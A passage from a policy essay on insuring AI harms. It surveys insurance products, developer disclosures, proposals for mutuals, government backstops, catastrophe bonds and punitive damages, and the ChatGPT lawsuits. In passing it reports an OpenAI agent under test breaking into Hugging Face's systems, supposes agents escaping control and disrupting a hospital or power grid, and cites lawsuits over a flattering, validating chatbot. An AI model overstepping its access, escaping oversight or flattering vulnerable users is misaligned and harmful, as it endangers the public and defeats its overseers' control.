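|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed standard | Munich Re evaluates the system first |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must meet AIUC's safety standard and pass quarterly tests |
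| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of EU AI rules | Only for businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models |

Like a pay-first scheme, Munich Re's design pays without anyone having to prove that the model's developer was careless. For example, if a bank and the insurer agreed on a maximum error rate of 3% for a loan-screening model, a rate of 5% would trigger payment. However, the money would go to the bank, not to applicants wrongly refused loans.

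AXA XL's condition leaves out firms that only use a service such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can inspect a model and its training data if the customer controls them, but can learn much less about a model that the customer rents, as most small businesses do.

Limits of $25 million to $50 million would cover many individual injuries and business losses but look small beside the largest claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 30 times AIUC's limit, to settle a copyright case. A claim over Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline only 812 Canadian dollars. Such a wide range makes it hard for an insurer to estimate an average loss.

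Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and testing. There seems to be demand. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But they weren't committing to buy, and a policy that covers a failure affecting many companies at once could cost far more than an extra 10%.

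### What the developers disclose

Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, and disclosed in its prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

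The filing gives more detail about past losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover other parties' losses without a limit (uncapped indemnities).

Anthropic can pay large claims itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had about $131 billion on hand before its shares were listed, so the settlement was about 1% of its funds. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The money is not set aside for victims, and much of it could be spent before a disaster.

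OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is also small for a company facing multibillion-dollar claims. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive that holds $1 billion of its parent's money shares the risk with outsiders only if it buys reinsurance.

Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that paid $300,000 and lost $10 million could recover at most 3% of its loss. The main exception is intellectual property claims, against which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect business customers. An injured person who isn't a customer could still sue the developer, because they haven't agreed to these terms, but they would have to prove that the developer was liable.

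### What cyber insurance did for security

Many insurers expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Narrow cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, and insurers gradually excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies. The market for separate cyber policies grew large after major data breaches between 2013 and 2017.

Cyber insurance succeeded commercially, but the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that it did little to improve security. According to CSIS's summary of their study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better protection. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers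 act more safely.

Trout (2026) replies to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but he finished the underlying research before joining, and the company did not fund it. He concedes part of the case against insurers and adds his own example. After some breaches, insurers brought in lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's liability but made it harder for the customer to prevent another breach.

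Trout argues that cyber insurers have since improved. They scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed on some basic protections to require. He also thinks that even crude pricing can restrain developers, because a premium that rises with use makes rapid growth more expensive whether or not the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

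His main argument is that an insurer covering every frontier developer would have more reason to prevent catastrophes than one with a small share of the market. Suppose safety research would cost $10 million and save insurers $50 million in claims. An insurer with 10% of the market would save only $5 million, so it would not pay for the research, while one that covered every developer would save the full $50 million. It would also have only a few customers to inspect, and a single disaster could ruin it.

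Evidence from cyber insurance doesn't refute this, because cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers. Trout's own evidence is weaker than his theory. He relies heavily on nuclear power, where regulators became stricter while insurers were inspecting plants. He also credits insurers with helping to halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable without proof of fault, but machinery also changed in those years.

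If catastrophes are very rare, a specialised insurer could inspect badly and charge too little for decades before anyone found out. A cyber insurer that makes the same mistakes soon sees them in its claims.

### Trout's compulsory cover

In his 2025 paper, Trout proposes that governments require the major frontier developers to buy insurance for catastrophic harm. He rejects a broad requirement for routine losses because the market and ordinary liability already give companies some reason to prevent them. The required insurance would cover the disasters that normal policies exclude. The law would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company and are not independent enough to discipline it.

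Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual. Each would pay a premium based on its safety and level of activity, and none would control the board. The policy would pay when a member was liable for a catastrophe, ideally under strict liability. American law already exempts insurers from many competition rules, though the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer that wanted to join.

If the developers did not cooperate, the government could make insurers offer the cover through a joint underwriting company, a shared pool for risks that insurers normally avoid. Trout expects this arrangement to lead to higher premiums and a more hostile relationship.

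A mutual would struggle to raise enough money from premiums. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, ignoring expenses and investment income, they would need 20 years to build up $20 billion, the most coverage Trout thinks any one company could buy commercially. To pay for a disaster in the second year, the mutual would need reinsurance, capital from its members or retrospective premiums. Trout favors a mutual less because it would pool losses than because its members would have a financial reason to study and prevent disasters.

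That depends on rivals being willing to supervise each other. American electricity companies mostly served separate areas when they set up their safety institute and mutual insurer, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A member might suspect that a rival had complained about its safety in order to delay its next model.

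### Private cover, an industry pool and the government

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. Stetler draws on American schemes for nuclear accidents, terrorism, crops, floods and medical negligence. He hopes that making safety practices a condition of insurance would let the government avoid rigid rules and licensing. This assumes that insurers can recognise which practices work.

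His middle layer would pool recurring losses, whereas the nuclear pool pays only after a large accident. The steadier flow of claims could provide more data for pricing, but the pool could also create moral hazard unless developers with more claims paid more into it.

Trout and colleagues sketch a structure closer to the nuclear one. Private insurance would cover about the first $500 million of a catastrophic loss. The industry would pay for a second layer in the low tens of billions, and the government would stand behind both. To illustrate, suppose the pool holds $25 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion:

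| Layer | Payment | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
| Industry pool | $25 billion | 25% |
| Government | $74.5 billion | 74.5% |

If five developers funded the pool equally, each would owe $5 billion. That is about 32 times the largest retrospective premium for a reactor, but far less than the $36 billion each would owe under a $200 billion limit. Keeping the pool affordable means that the government pays most of a very large loss.

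The law would also have to define what counts as one event. Suppose a fault in a shared model costs 10,000 firms $1 million each. The pool would pay $9.5 billion if these losses counted as one $10 billion event, but nothing if they counted separately, because each is far below $500 million. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, any such failures they cannot insure. Until somebody creates a pool, the firms would bear much of the loss.

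CSIS recommends a similar backstop and wants Congress to specify in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. It cites a dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The drug company Merck did not settle its $1.4 billion claim until January 2024. Insurers could make the same argument after an AI disaster if, for example, a foreign government had used the model.

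Deciding when to set up a government backstop is also difficult. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare the backstop but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. Leung and colleagues consider a backstop the best source of money for the worst losses but also the hardest to achieve politically, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Waiting for a disaster could be expensive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they withdrew terrorism cover and construction projects stalled. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers reacted the same way.

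They also warn against copying the terrorism insurance programme that Congress set up in 2002. They think it works as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Under their proposal, the industry would bear losses before the government does.

### Reti and Weil's catastrophe bonds

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil explain how investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not. They base their proposal on catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

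Reti and Weil assume that investors can expect to lose 2% of their money per year on average. Because the risk is new and hard to model, they add four to six times that amount:

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%

2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

Developers would therefore pay five to seven dollars for every dollar of expected loss. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds of about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

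They consider three triggers:

- **A court award.** This would match the harm closely, but victims might wait years.
- **A measurable event**, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources. Payment would be fast, but the event might not reflect the damage.
- **Total losses across the industry.** Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to take care.

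A bond could combine both kinds of trigger, for example by moving money into escrow after a measurable event and releasing it when a court confirms liability. Leung and colleagues see the lack of a suitable AI measure as the main obstacle. A bond triggered by a model escaping its developer's control would pay nothing if terrorists made a weapon using a model that followed their instructions.

Unlike retrospective premiums, the bonds make money available before a disaster and don't depend on the developers staying solvent. But $500 million is only about the size of the private insurance layer for a nuclear site.

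Reti and Weil also want the coupon to depend on an independent safety index, so that safer developers pay less. This incentive would be weak at the initial size. For a developer with $100 million of bonds, a rise in the coupon from 10% to 14% would cost $4 million a year, a very small expense for Anthropic.

Investors may also be reluctant, because an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane seldom moves the whole stock market. Investors could offset this by betting against technology shares. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not know how to judge the danger.

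### Shared liability and punitive damages

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals, even without a shared insurance policy.

Under this plan, the responsible company pays first with everything it has, whereas companies in the nuclear pool pay equal shares. The plan provides enough money only if the other developers are rich at the time, and a disaster that bankrupted one developer would probably reduce the value of them all. Trout lists the plan among several market-based alternatives to insurance and objects that they reinvent what an established industry already does.

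Weil, a law professor, made a different proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because developers would be judgment-proof after the worst disasters, he would let courts act earlier. They could award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In simple form:

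punitive damages = expected harm that the developer could not pay for ÷ chance of a near miss

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage that nobody could pay for. The expected harm is $100 million. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss that leads to a successful claim, the punitive damages would be:

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

An agent that escaped its developer's control and disrupted a hospital for a day might do $5 million of harm, yet the developer could owe more than $10 billion in damages. The amount depends on two probabilities that a court would find very hard to estimate. If the catastrophe were ten times less likely, the damages would fall to $1 billion. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, so the law would have to change.

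Weil's plan would give developers a reason to be careful, but it would not set money aside for the victims of a later catastrophe. Another of Trout's proposals, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), partly shares this limitation. The government would act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to risk, which private forecasters would compete to estimate. In the example above, the charge would be about $100 million in advance instead of $10 billion after a near miss. The government would spend the revenue on safety research, so taxpayers would probably have to pay if the disaster happened anyway.

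### A $100 billion disaster under each plan

The plans would divide the same loss very differently. The table gives figures in billions of dollars and assumes that there are five developers, that the responsible one can pay $40 billion from its own resources, and that the other four can pay whatever they owe. The mutual provides $20 billion of cover, and the bonds provide $500 million. In the layered plan, the layers replace the developer's own liability, as they do for nuclear accidents.

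| Plan | Insurance, pool or bonds | Responsible developer | Other developers | Government | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's mutual | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Private cover, pool and government | 25.5 | 0 | 0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Catastrophe bonds | 0.5 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 59.5 |
| Friedman's shared liability | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Weil's punitive damages | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Only the layered plan and Friedman's would pay victims in full. The responsible developer would pay least under the layered plan, only its $5 billion share of the pool, so that plan relies most on inspections and risk-based premiums to keep developers careful. Under Friedman's plan, the other four developers would pay $15 billion each. The plans could also be combined, and Trout and colleagues suggest using a mutual, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop together.

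### What legislatures have done

No legislature appears to have required frontier AI developers to buy insurance for the harm their models cause. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory insurance based on the scheme for nuclear power.

The European Parliament came closest to mandating AI insurance in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses, so it was designed for accidents rather than catastrophes. The Commission's later proposal, the AI Liability Directive, did not require insurance, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

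China is trying to increase the supply of cover instead. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that make AI a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves.

American lawmakers have concentrated on audits. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to be audited. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A Connecticut law allows up to five licensed verifiers in a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027, and the verifiers' findings would count as evidence in civil cases.

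Independent checks could help insurers set premiums, but some bills proposing them would make compensation harder to get. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from injury claims if they met a private body's standards. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would have courts presume that a developer was not liable for the type of harm an auditor had checked for. An injured person could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had acted wrongly on purpose, misled the auditor or hidden a serious risk.

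## A pay-first rule applied to frontier AI

A bill like Ohio's would make injured people prove more before an AI developer had to pay them, while a pay-first rule would let them prove less before being paid. No country appears to have tried such a rule for general-purpose AI, and few authors have considered how it might work.

### Interface's case for copying the motor model

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, applies the British motor scheme to AI agents. To win an ordinary claim, a victim has to identify a harm, trace it to someone, and show that reasonable care would have prevented it. All three are harder with agents, because one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third write the software that connects it to the web. The victim may not know that an agent was involved. Interface therefore recommends specialised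 insurance, with insurers compensating victims promptly and then seeking reimbursement from whoever was responsible.

The brief bases responsibility on control, using five levels of autonomy. An agent at level 1 does a narrow task under close supervision, while one at level 5 decides and acts with minimal human involvement. Users would generally be responsible for agents at levels 1 to 3, and developers would bear more liability at levels 4 and 5. For example, a shop manager who approves every order an agent drafts would be responsible for a bad order, but would be less responsible if the agent had managed the purchasing budget alone for a month.

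Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer pay and "does not affect any other person's liability". Interface therefore overstates what the motor scheme does when it describes British law as already shifting liability from users to manufacturers and software companies. A country that copied the scheme for AI would compensate victims without making developers any more liable than they are now.

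Interface concedes that the comparison is limited because cars operate in a more bounded setting than AI agents. A regulator must also approve a self-driving car before anyone uses it, while agents need no such approval. Users who expected to escape liability might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so Interface wants users to keep some responsibility for choosing and overseeing an agent.

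*Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American law, also considers cars and AI agents together. It proposes easing the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars, while imposing strict liability and compulsory insurance for some AI harms.

Interface leaves the terms of its insurance scheme open. The two designs below and the figures used to test them are illustrative and do not come from any published proposal.

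### The choices a law must make

In the deployer-first design, every business that deploys a covered AI system must insure it, as a motorist insures a car. That insurer pays the victim and can then seek reimbursement from the developer. In the developer-first design, the developer's insurer pays, regardless of who was using the model.

| Choice | Deployer-first | Developer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered AI system causes harm while the policyholder is using it | A covered model causes harm, whoever is using it |
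| Payer | The deployer's insurer | The developer's insurer |
| Covered loss | Death, injury, damaged property or data, and misdirected money, if outsiders suffer the loss | The same, including the deployer's own losses |
| Cap | $10 million per event | $20 billion per event |
| Recovery | From the developer, if it was liable to the victim | From a deployer or user at fault, such as one who disabled safeguards |
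| Source of funds | Premiums from all businesses that deploy AI | Premiums from a few developers, which pass them on in their prices |

The condition that triggers payment is harder to define for AI than for cars. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* relies on a government list of vehicles, so an AI law would need its own list or a definition of covered models. It would also have to account for the difference between acting and advising. An agent that deletes a database does the damage itself, but a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms only people who follow it. A rule that copied the British test, which requires that nobody is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it, would cover the agent but probably miss the chatbot, leaving most of the families now suing OpenAI without compensation under the rule.

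Financial loss is the hardest part of the cover to define. According to Pinsent Masons' account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, English law imposes no liability for economic harm unless one party has assumed a responsibility to the other, usually through a contract. The motor scheme also excludes purely financial losses. An AI scheme that did the same would not help someone whose savings an AI agent had sent to the wrong account. But if the scheme paid for all lost trade, one faulty update could produce claims from businesses several steps removed from the customer who installed it. The table therefore includes misdirected money and excludes lost trade.

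What an insurer can recover from an AI developer depends on whose rights it inherits. If it inherits the deployer's rights, the deployer's contract may limit the developer's liability to a year's fees. Under section 5 of the British Act, the motor insurer instead takes over the victim's claim against the manufacturer, and an injured third party has not agreed to any such limit. An AI law should copy that rule. The insurer would still have to prove negligence or a defect, which British motor insurers already expect to be difficult.

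The developer-first insurer has no claim of this kind, because the company best placed to prevent the harm is its own customer. The premium and policy conditions have to supply the incentive instead. Imagine that $30 million of extra testing would prevent $100 million of claims a year:

- **Deployer-first:** if insurers recover 20% of what they pay, the developer saves $20 million, so the testing doesn't pay for itself.
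- **Developer-first:** if the policy makes the developer reimburse 25% of each claim, it saves $25 million, which is still too little. But if its insurer also notices the improvement and passes on half of its own $75 million saving through a lower premium, the developer saves $62.5 million in total.

The second design therefore works better only if the insurer can tell that the model has become safer. Insurers can normally reject claims when a customer breaks the policy's conditions, but a pay-first rule would have to stop them from rejecting victims' claims on those grounds. The insurer would pay the victim and then demand the money back from the developer.

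Trout finds that insurance improves safety most when the law channels liability to one party, without requiring proof of fault. That favours a rule under which the developer's insurer pays first. Such a rule would also be simpler to enforce, because a regulator could check a handful of policies instead of millions.

### A death linked to a chatbot

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the state's courts grouped the cases because they raise common questions of law and fact about GPT-4o. The cases are still at an early stage, as the judge chose the claimants' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability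 cases* (2026).

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Carrier Management (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company blames his "misuse" of the product and says he broke terms of service that prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm, according to TechSpot. It also says ChatGPT pointed him to support more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

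A pay-first rule would spare the Raines from proving that OpenAI was careless or that ChatGPT was defective. But OpenAI's defence is largely about causation and the boy's own conduct, and the payer could raise both too. The rule would therefore remove less of the dispute than it does after a car crash, where the physical cause of a broken leg is usually obvious.

The British Act offers a way to deal with terms of service. Apart from narrow exceptions for software, it prevents anyone from limiting the insurer's duty by a term in the policy "or in any other way". A similar clause for AI would stop an insurer from rejecting a claim because a child had broken a chatbot's terms. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the payer could reduce compensation for contributory negligence, as a motor insurer can. Such a reduction would be harsh when the victim was a child, or was in a mental health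 crisis that the chatbot allegedly made worse.

Other suits involve different chains of events:

- **Medical advice.** The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If she followed it, the link to her death is fairly direct.
- **A user who kills someone else.** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit says that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). She had agreed to no terms of service, and nobody could blame her for misusing the product.
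- **A planned crime.** A woman says that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce warned that difficulty in proving causation could leave "liability gaps" when autonomous systems make decisions, according to the Law Gazette. One answer would be to presume causation whenever a victim had discussed the subject with a chatbot, but the numbers show why a loose presumption would fail. If a chatbot has 500 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which is close to the world average, 50,000 users will die that way even if the chatbot has no effect at all. Paying $2 million for each death would cost:

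50,000 × $2 million = $100 billion a year

A stricter test might require that the conversations contributed substantially to the death. A panel that included doctors could read the chat records and decide within a few months. If it accepted claims for 100 deaths a year, compensation would total $200 million, or 40 cents per user. So a scheme could easily afford to compensate these families if it had a workable way to tell their cases from the rest.

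Whether the deployer's or the developer's insurer pays first hardly matters in the OpenAI suits, because OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public. The same insurer would pay either way and would have no separate developer to pursue. The choice matters more when a small company builds a companion app on another company's model. Under a deployer-first rule, the family could claim against the company they know, but that company may have let its policy lapse. A developer-first rule would give them a more reliable payer, but they would need to find out which model the app used.

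A law would also have to settle whether to cover victims abroad. The British motor rule covers accidents in Great Britain, and an American AI scheme could likewise cover only harm in the United States. That would exclude the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon, even though his father is suing in San Francisco (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

Some of the litigation would continue under any pay-first rule. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and PBS reports that Florida's attorney general called the case the first of its kind by a state. Eight more states followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and compensating a bereaved family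 would resolve neither complaint.

### One fault in thousands of firms

Suppose 5,000 firms use the same accounting agent, and a faulty update makes it corrupt their records and send payments to the wrong accounts. Each firm spends $400,000 repairing its records, and its customers and suppliers lose $100,000.

Causation should be easier to establish than in the chatbot cases, since records of the agent's actions could show that it changed the files. It is less clear that the rule should cover an outage. If the model goes offline for a day, firms may lose orders, but the AI hasn't acted. Excluding such losses would be sensible, because firms can buy business interruption cover and the potential claims are enormous.

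| | Deployer-first | Developer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' losses | $500 million, paid by the firms' insurers | $500 million, paid by the developer's insurer |
| Firms' own losses | Not covered | $2 billion, paid by the developer's insurer |
| First payment by each insurer | $10 million, if 50 insurers share the claims equally | $2.5 billion |

The second row differs because the motor model doesn't cover damage to the self-driving car itself. If the same rule applied to AI, deployers would have to repair their own records or buy separate cover. Under the developer-first rule, deployers also count as outsiders, so the developer's insurer pays them.

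It is debatable whether a pay-first rule should cover firms' own losses. A bank can negotiate with a developer and might prefer a cheaper service with limited liability, whereas a dental practice has to accept the standard terms. A law could let large firms opt out of this cover but keep it compulsory for small ones. It could also reduce the payment to a firm that had ignored a warning to keep backups.

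A deployer-first rule has the advantage of spreading the initial cost. Fifty insurers could each pay $10 million without much trouble, then jointly bring a claim large enough to justify the legal costs. But if they won, the developer would owe the $500 million after all. Spreading claims also would not protect the insurers from a larger fault. If the update had affected 500,000 firms, each of the 50 insurers would owe outsiders $1 billion.

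The caps make the definition of an event important. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify the "unifying factors" that combine separate losses. A law could treat all losses from the same fault in the same model as one event. The developer's insurer would then owe at most $20 billion for a single bad update. If losses exceeded that, victims would depend on whoever funded the next layer for the rest.

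### Funding a $100 billion catastrophe

Requiring the deployer's insurer to pay first fails in the largest cases, partly because there may be no deployer. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems was still being tested and acted without direct human instruction. There was therefore no deployer's policy to claim on. Even where there is a deployer, a $10 million policy would cover only 0.01% of a $100 billion loss.

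If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and disabled part of a power grid for weeks, investigators could probably show that it caused the blackout, but lawyers would argue over how much of the damage came from the grid's own weaknesses. A clear rule would count all physical damage and injuries from the blackout but leave out the wider economic slowdown.

The funding calculation rests on four assumptions: the disaster costs exactly $100 billion, it has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, developers' safety doesn't change, and five developers share the cost equally. The expected loss is:

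0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million a year

That is $100 million per developer, which seems affordable. But victims would need up to $100 billion as soon as the harm occurs, and the premiums collected by then may cover only a small fraction of it.

If developers paid $500 million a year into a reserve fund, it would take 200 years to reach $100 billion, and the chance of a disaster before then would be about 63%. With investment returns of 3% a year after inflation, it would take about 66 years, and the chance would still be about 28%.

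Private investors could supply the full sum from the start. If they wanted a 10% annual return on the capital at risk, as in the insurance example at the start, the yearly premium would be:

$0.5 billion + 10% × $99.5 billion = $10.45 billion

Developers would pay about 21 times the expected loss. The catastrophe bond formula in AI Frontiers gives a lower price, about $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. But investors would have to put up at least 20 times the proposal's forecast of what they will supply within years.

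With retrospective premiums, developers pay nothing extra in a normal year and owe $20 billion each after the disaster. If the developer responsible goes bankrupt, the other four owe $25 billion each. This avoids tying up capital for decades, but developers would probably owe the money just as AI shares collapsed.

A developer worth $500 billion could raise $20 billion by selling new shares equal to about 4% of the company. If its value had fallen by 80%, it would have to sell about 17%, if it could find buyers. Regulators might also have suspended its most profitable models. The law could require bank guarantees in advance, but a bank would charge heavily for a guarantee that it would have to honor only when the whole industry was in trouble.

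A government acting as a backstop can borrow $100 billion quickly, so it can pay victims without waiting for developers to find the money. If it charged developers the expected loss of $500 million a year, it would collect $10 billion over 20 years and face about a 10% chance of a disaster that cost it $100 billion in that time.

Developers that expect the government to pay may take less care, an effect that Trout calls charity hazard. But they might expect a bailout after a $100 billion disaster even without a formal scheme. A government backstop that charges a fee at least makes them pay for the protection beforehand, and a fee based on each developer's safety gives them a reason to reduce the risk.

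Nobody knows the true probability, and the right fee is proportional to it.

| Annual chance | Expected loss, and so the government's fee | Fee per developer | Premium if investors supply all the capital | Chance of a disaster within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 million | $10 million | $10.0 billion | 1% |
| 0.5% | $500 million | $100 million | $10.45 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $5 billion | $1 billion | $14.5 billion | 64% |

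If the probability of disaster rises a hundredfold, the government's fee also rises a hundredfold, but the private premium rises by less than 50%. Most of the private premium pays for keeping the money available, which costs almost the same however likely the disaster is. Disagreement about the probability therefore matters less to private investors than to taxpayers. If the government charged for a 0.5% risk and the real risk was 5%, the fee would cover a tenth of the expected loss.

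*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes estimating the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It would discourage falsely low answers by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted. This could penalize a developer for lying, but it could not correct an error that most of the experts shared.

On these assumptions, the sources of money work best in combination. If a million people needed help after the blackout, emergency payments of $5,000 each would cost $5 billion. Setting aside $500 million a year could build a reserve of that size in ten years. The government would then advance the rest and recover part of it from the industry. If it sought $25 billion over ten years, each developer would owe $500 million a year, which is far easier to raise than $20 billion at once. Taxpayers would still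 bear about $70 billion.

### Deliberate misuse and open-weight models

The worst harm from AI may come from criminals who use it as a tool. The British government wanted motor insurers to pay the victims of hacked cars. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a patient whose hospital loses power is equally innocent whether an AI agent malfunctioned or a criminal instructed it.

The difficulty is deciding how much the AI contributed. A pay-first rule could cover misuse only when the model gave substantial help that the criminal could not easily have got elsewhere. If a gang used a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, the patients would probably qualify, because the gang may have had no other way in. Victims of a fraudster who used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter probably would not, since the fraudster could have managed without it. The Florida State University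 case would depend on what ChatGPT contributed beyond information the gunman could have found with a search engine.

A deployer-first rule would seldom help these victims, because criminals don't buy liability insurance. Under a developer-first rule, the developer's insurer would pay them and would have a reason to demand better safeguards. The insurer could in theory recover the money from the criminal, but most criminals would have too few assets to pay. Developers would object that they were paying for crimes they had tried to prevent. Motor insurers similarly fund compensation for the victims of uninsured drivers, although the sums are much smaller.

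Neither design covers an open-weight model unless somebody insures it. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how they use the model or withdraw it after a fault appears. The developer may also be in another country or have no money. An insurer could not measure the exposure base, because nobody has to report how often they run a copy.

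If a business offers an open-weight model to customers, the law could treat that business as the developer and require it to buy insurance. That would not cover harm caused by a criminal with a private copy, so a scheme would also need a payer of last resort like the Motor Insurers' Bureau. A levy on insured developers is the obvious way to fund this payer. If insured developers' own models caused $800 million of covered losses a year and uninsured models caused another $200 million, the levy would add 25% to those developers' claims costs.

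Insured developers would then subsidise competitors who paid nothing, which could push customers towards the uninsured models. A levy on cloud computing would be fairer, because large models need a lot of computing power whoever made them. But it would also tax a lot of harmless use, and a criminal with enough hardware could still avoid it. Requiring insurance before anyone published the weights would be more direct, but the insurer would be covering an unlimited number of uses it had no power to stop. Many universities and small companies probably couldn't buy such a policy, so the requirement could effectively ban them from publishing weights.

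### Objections to paying first

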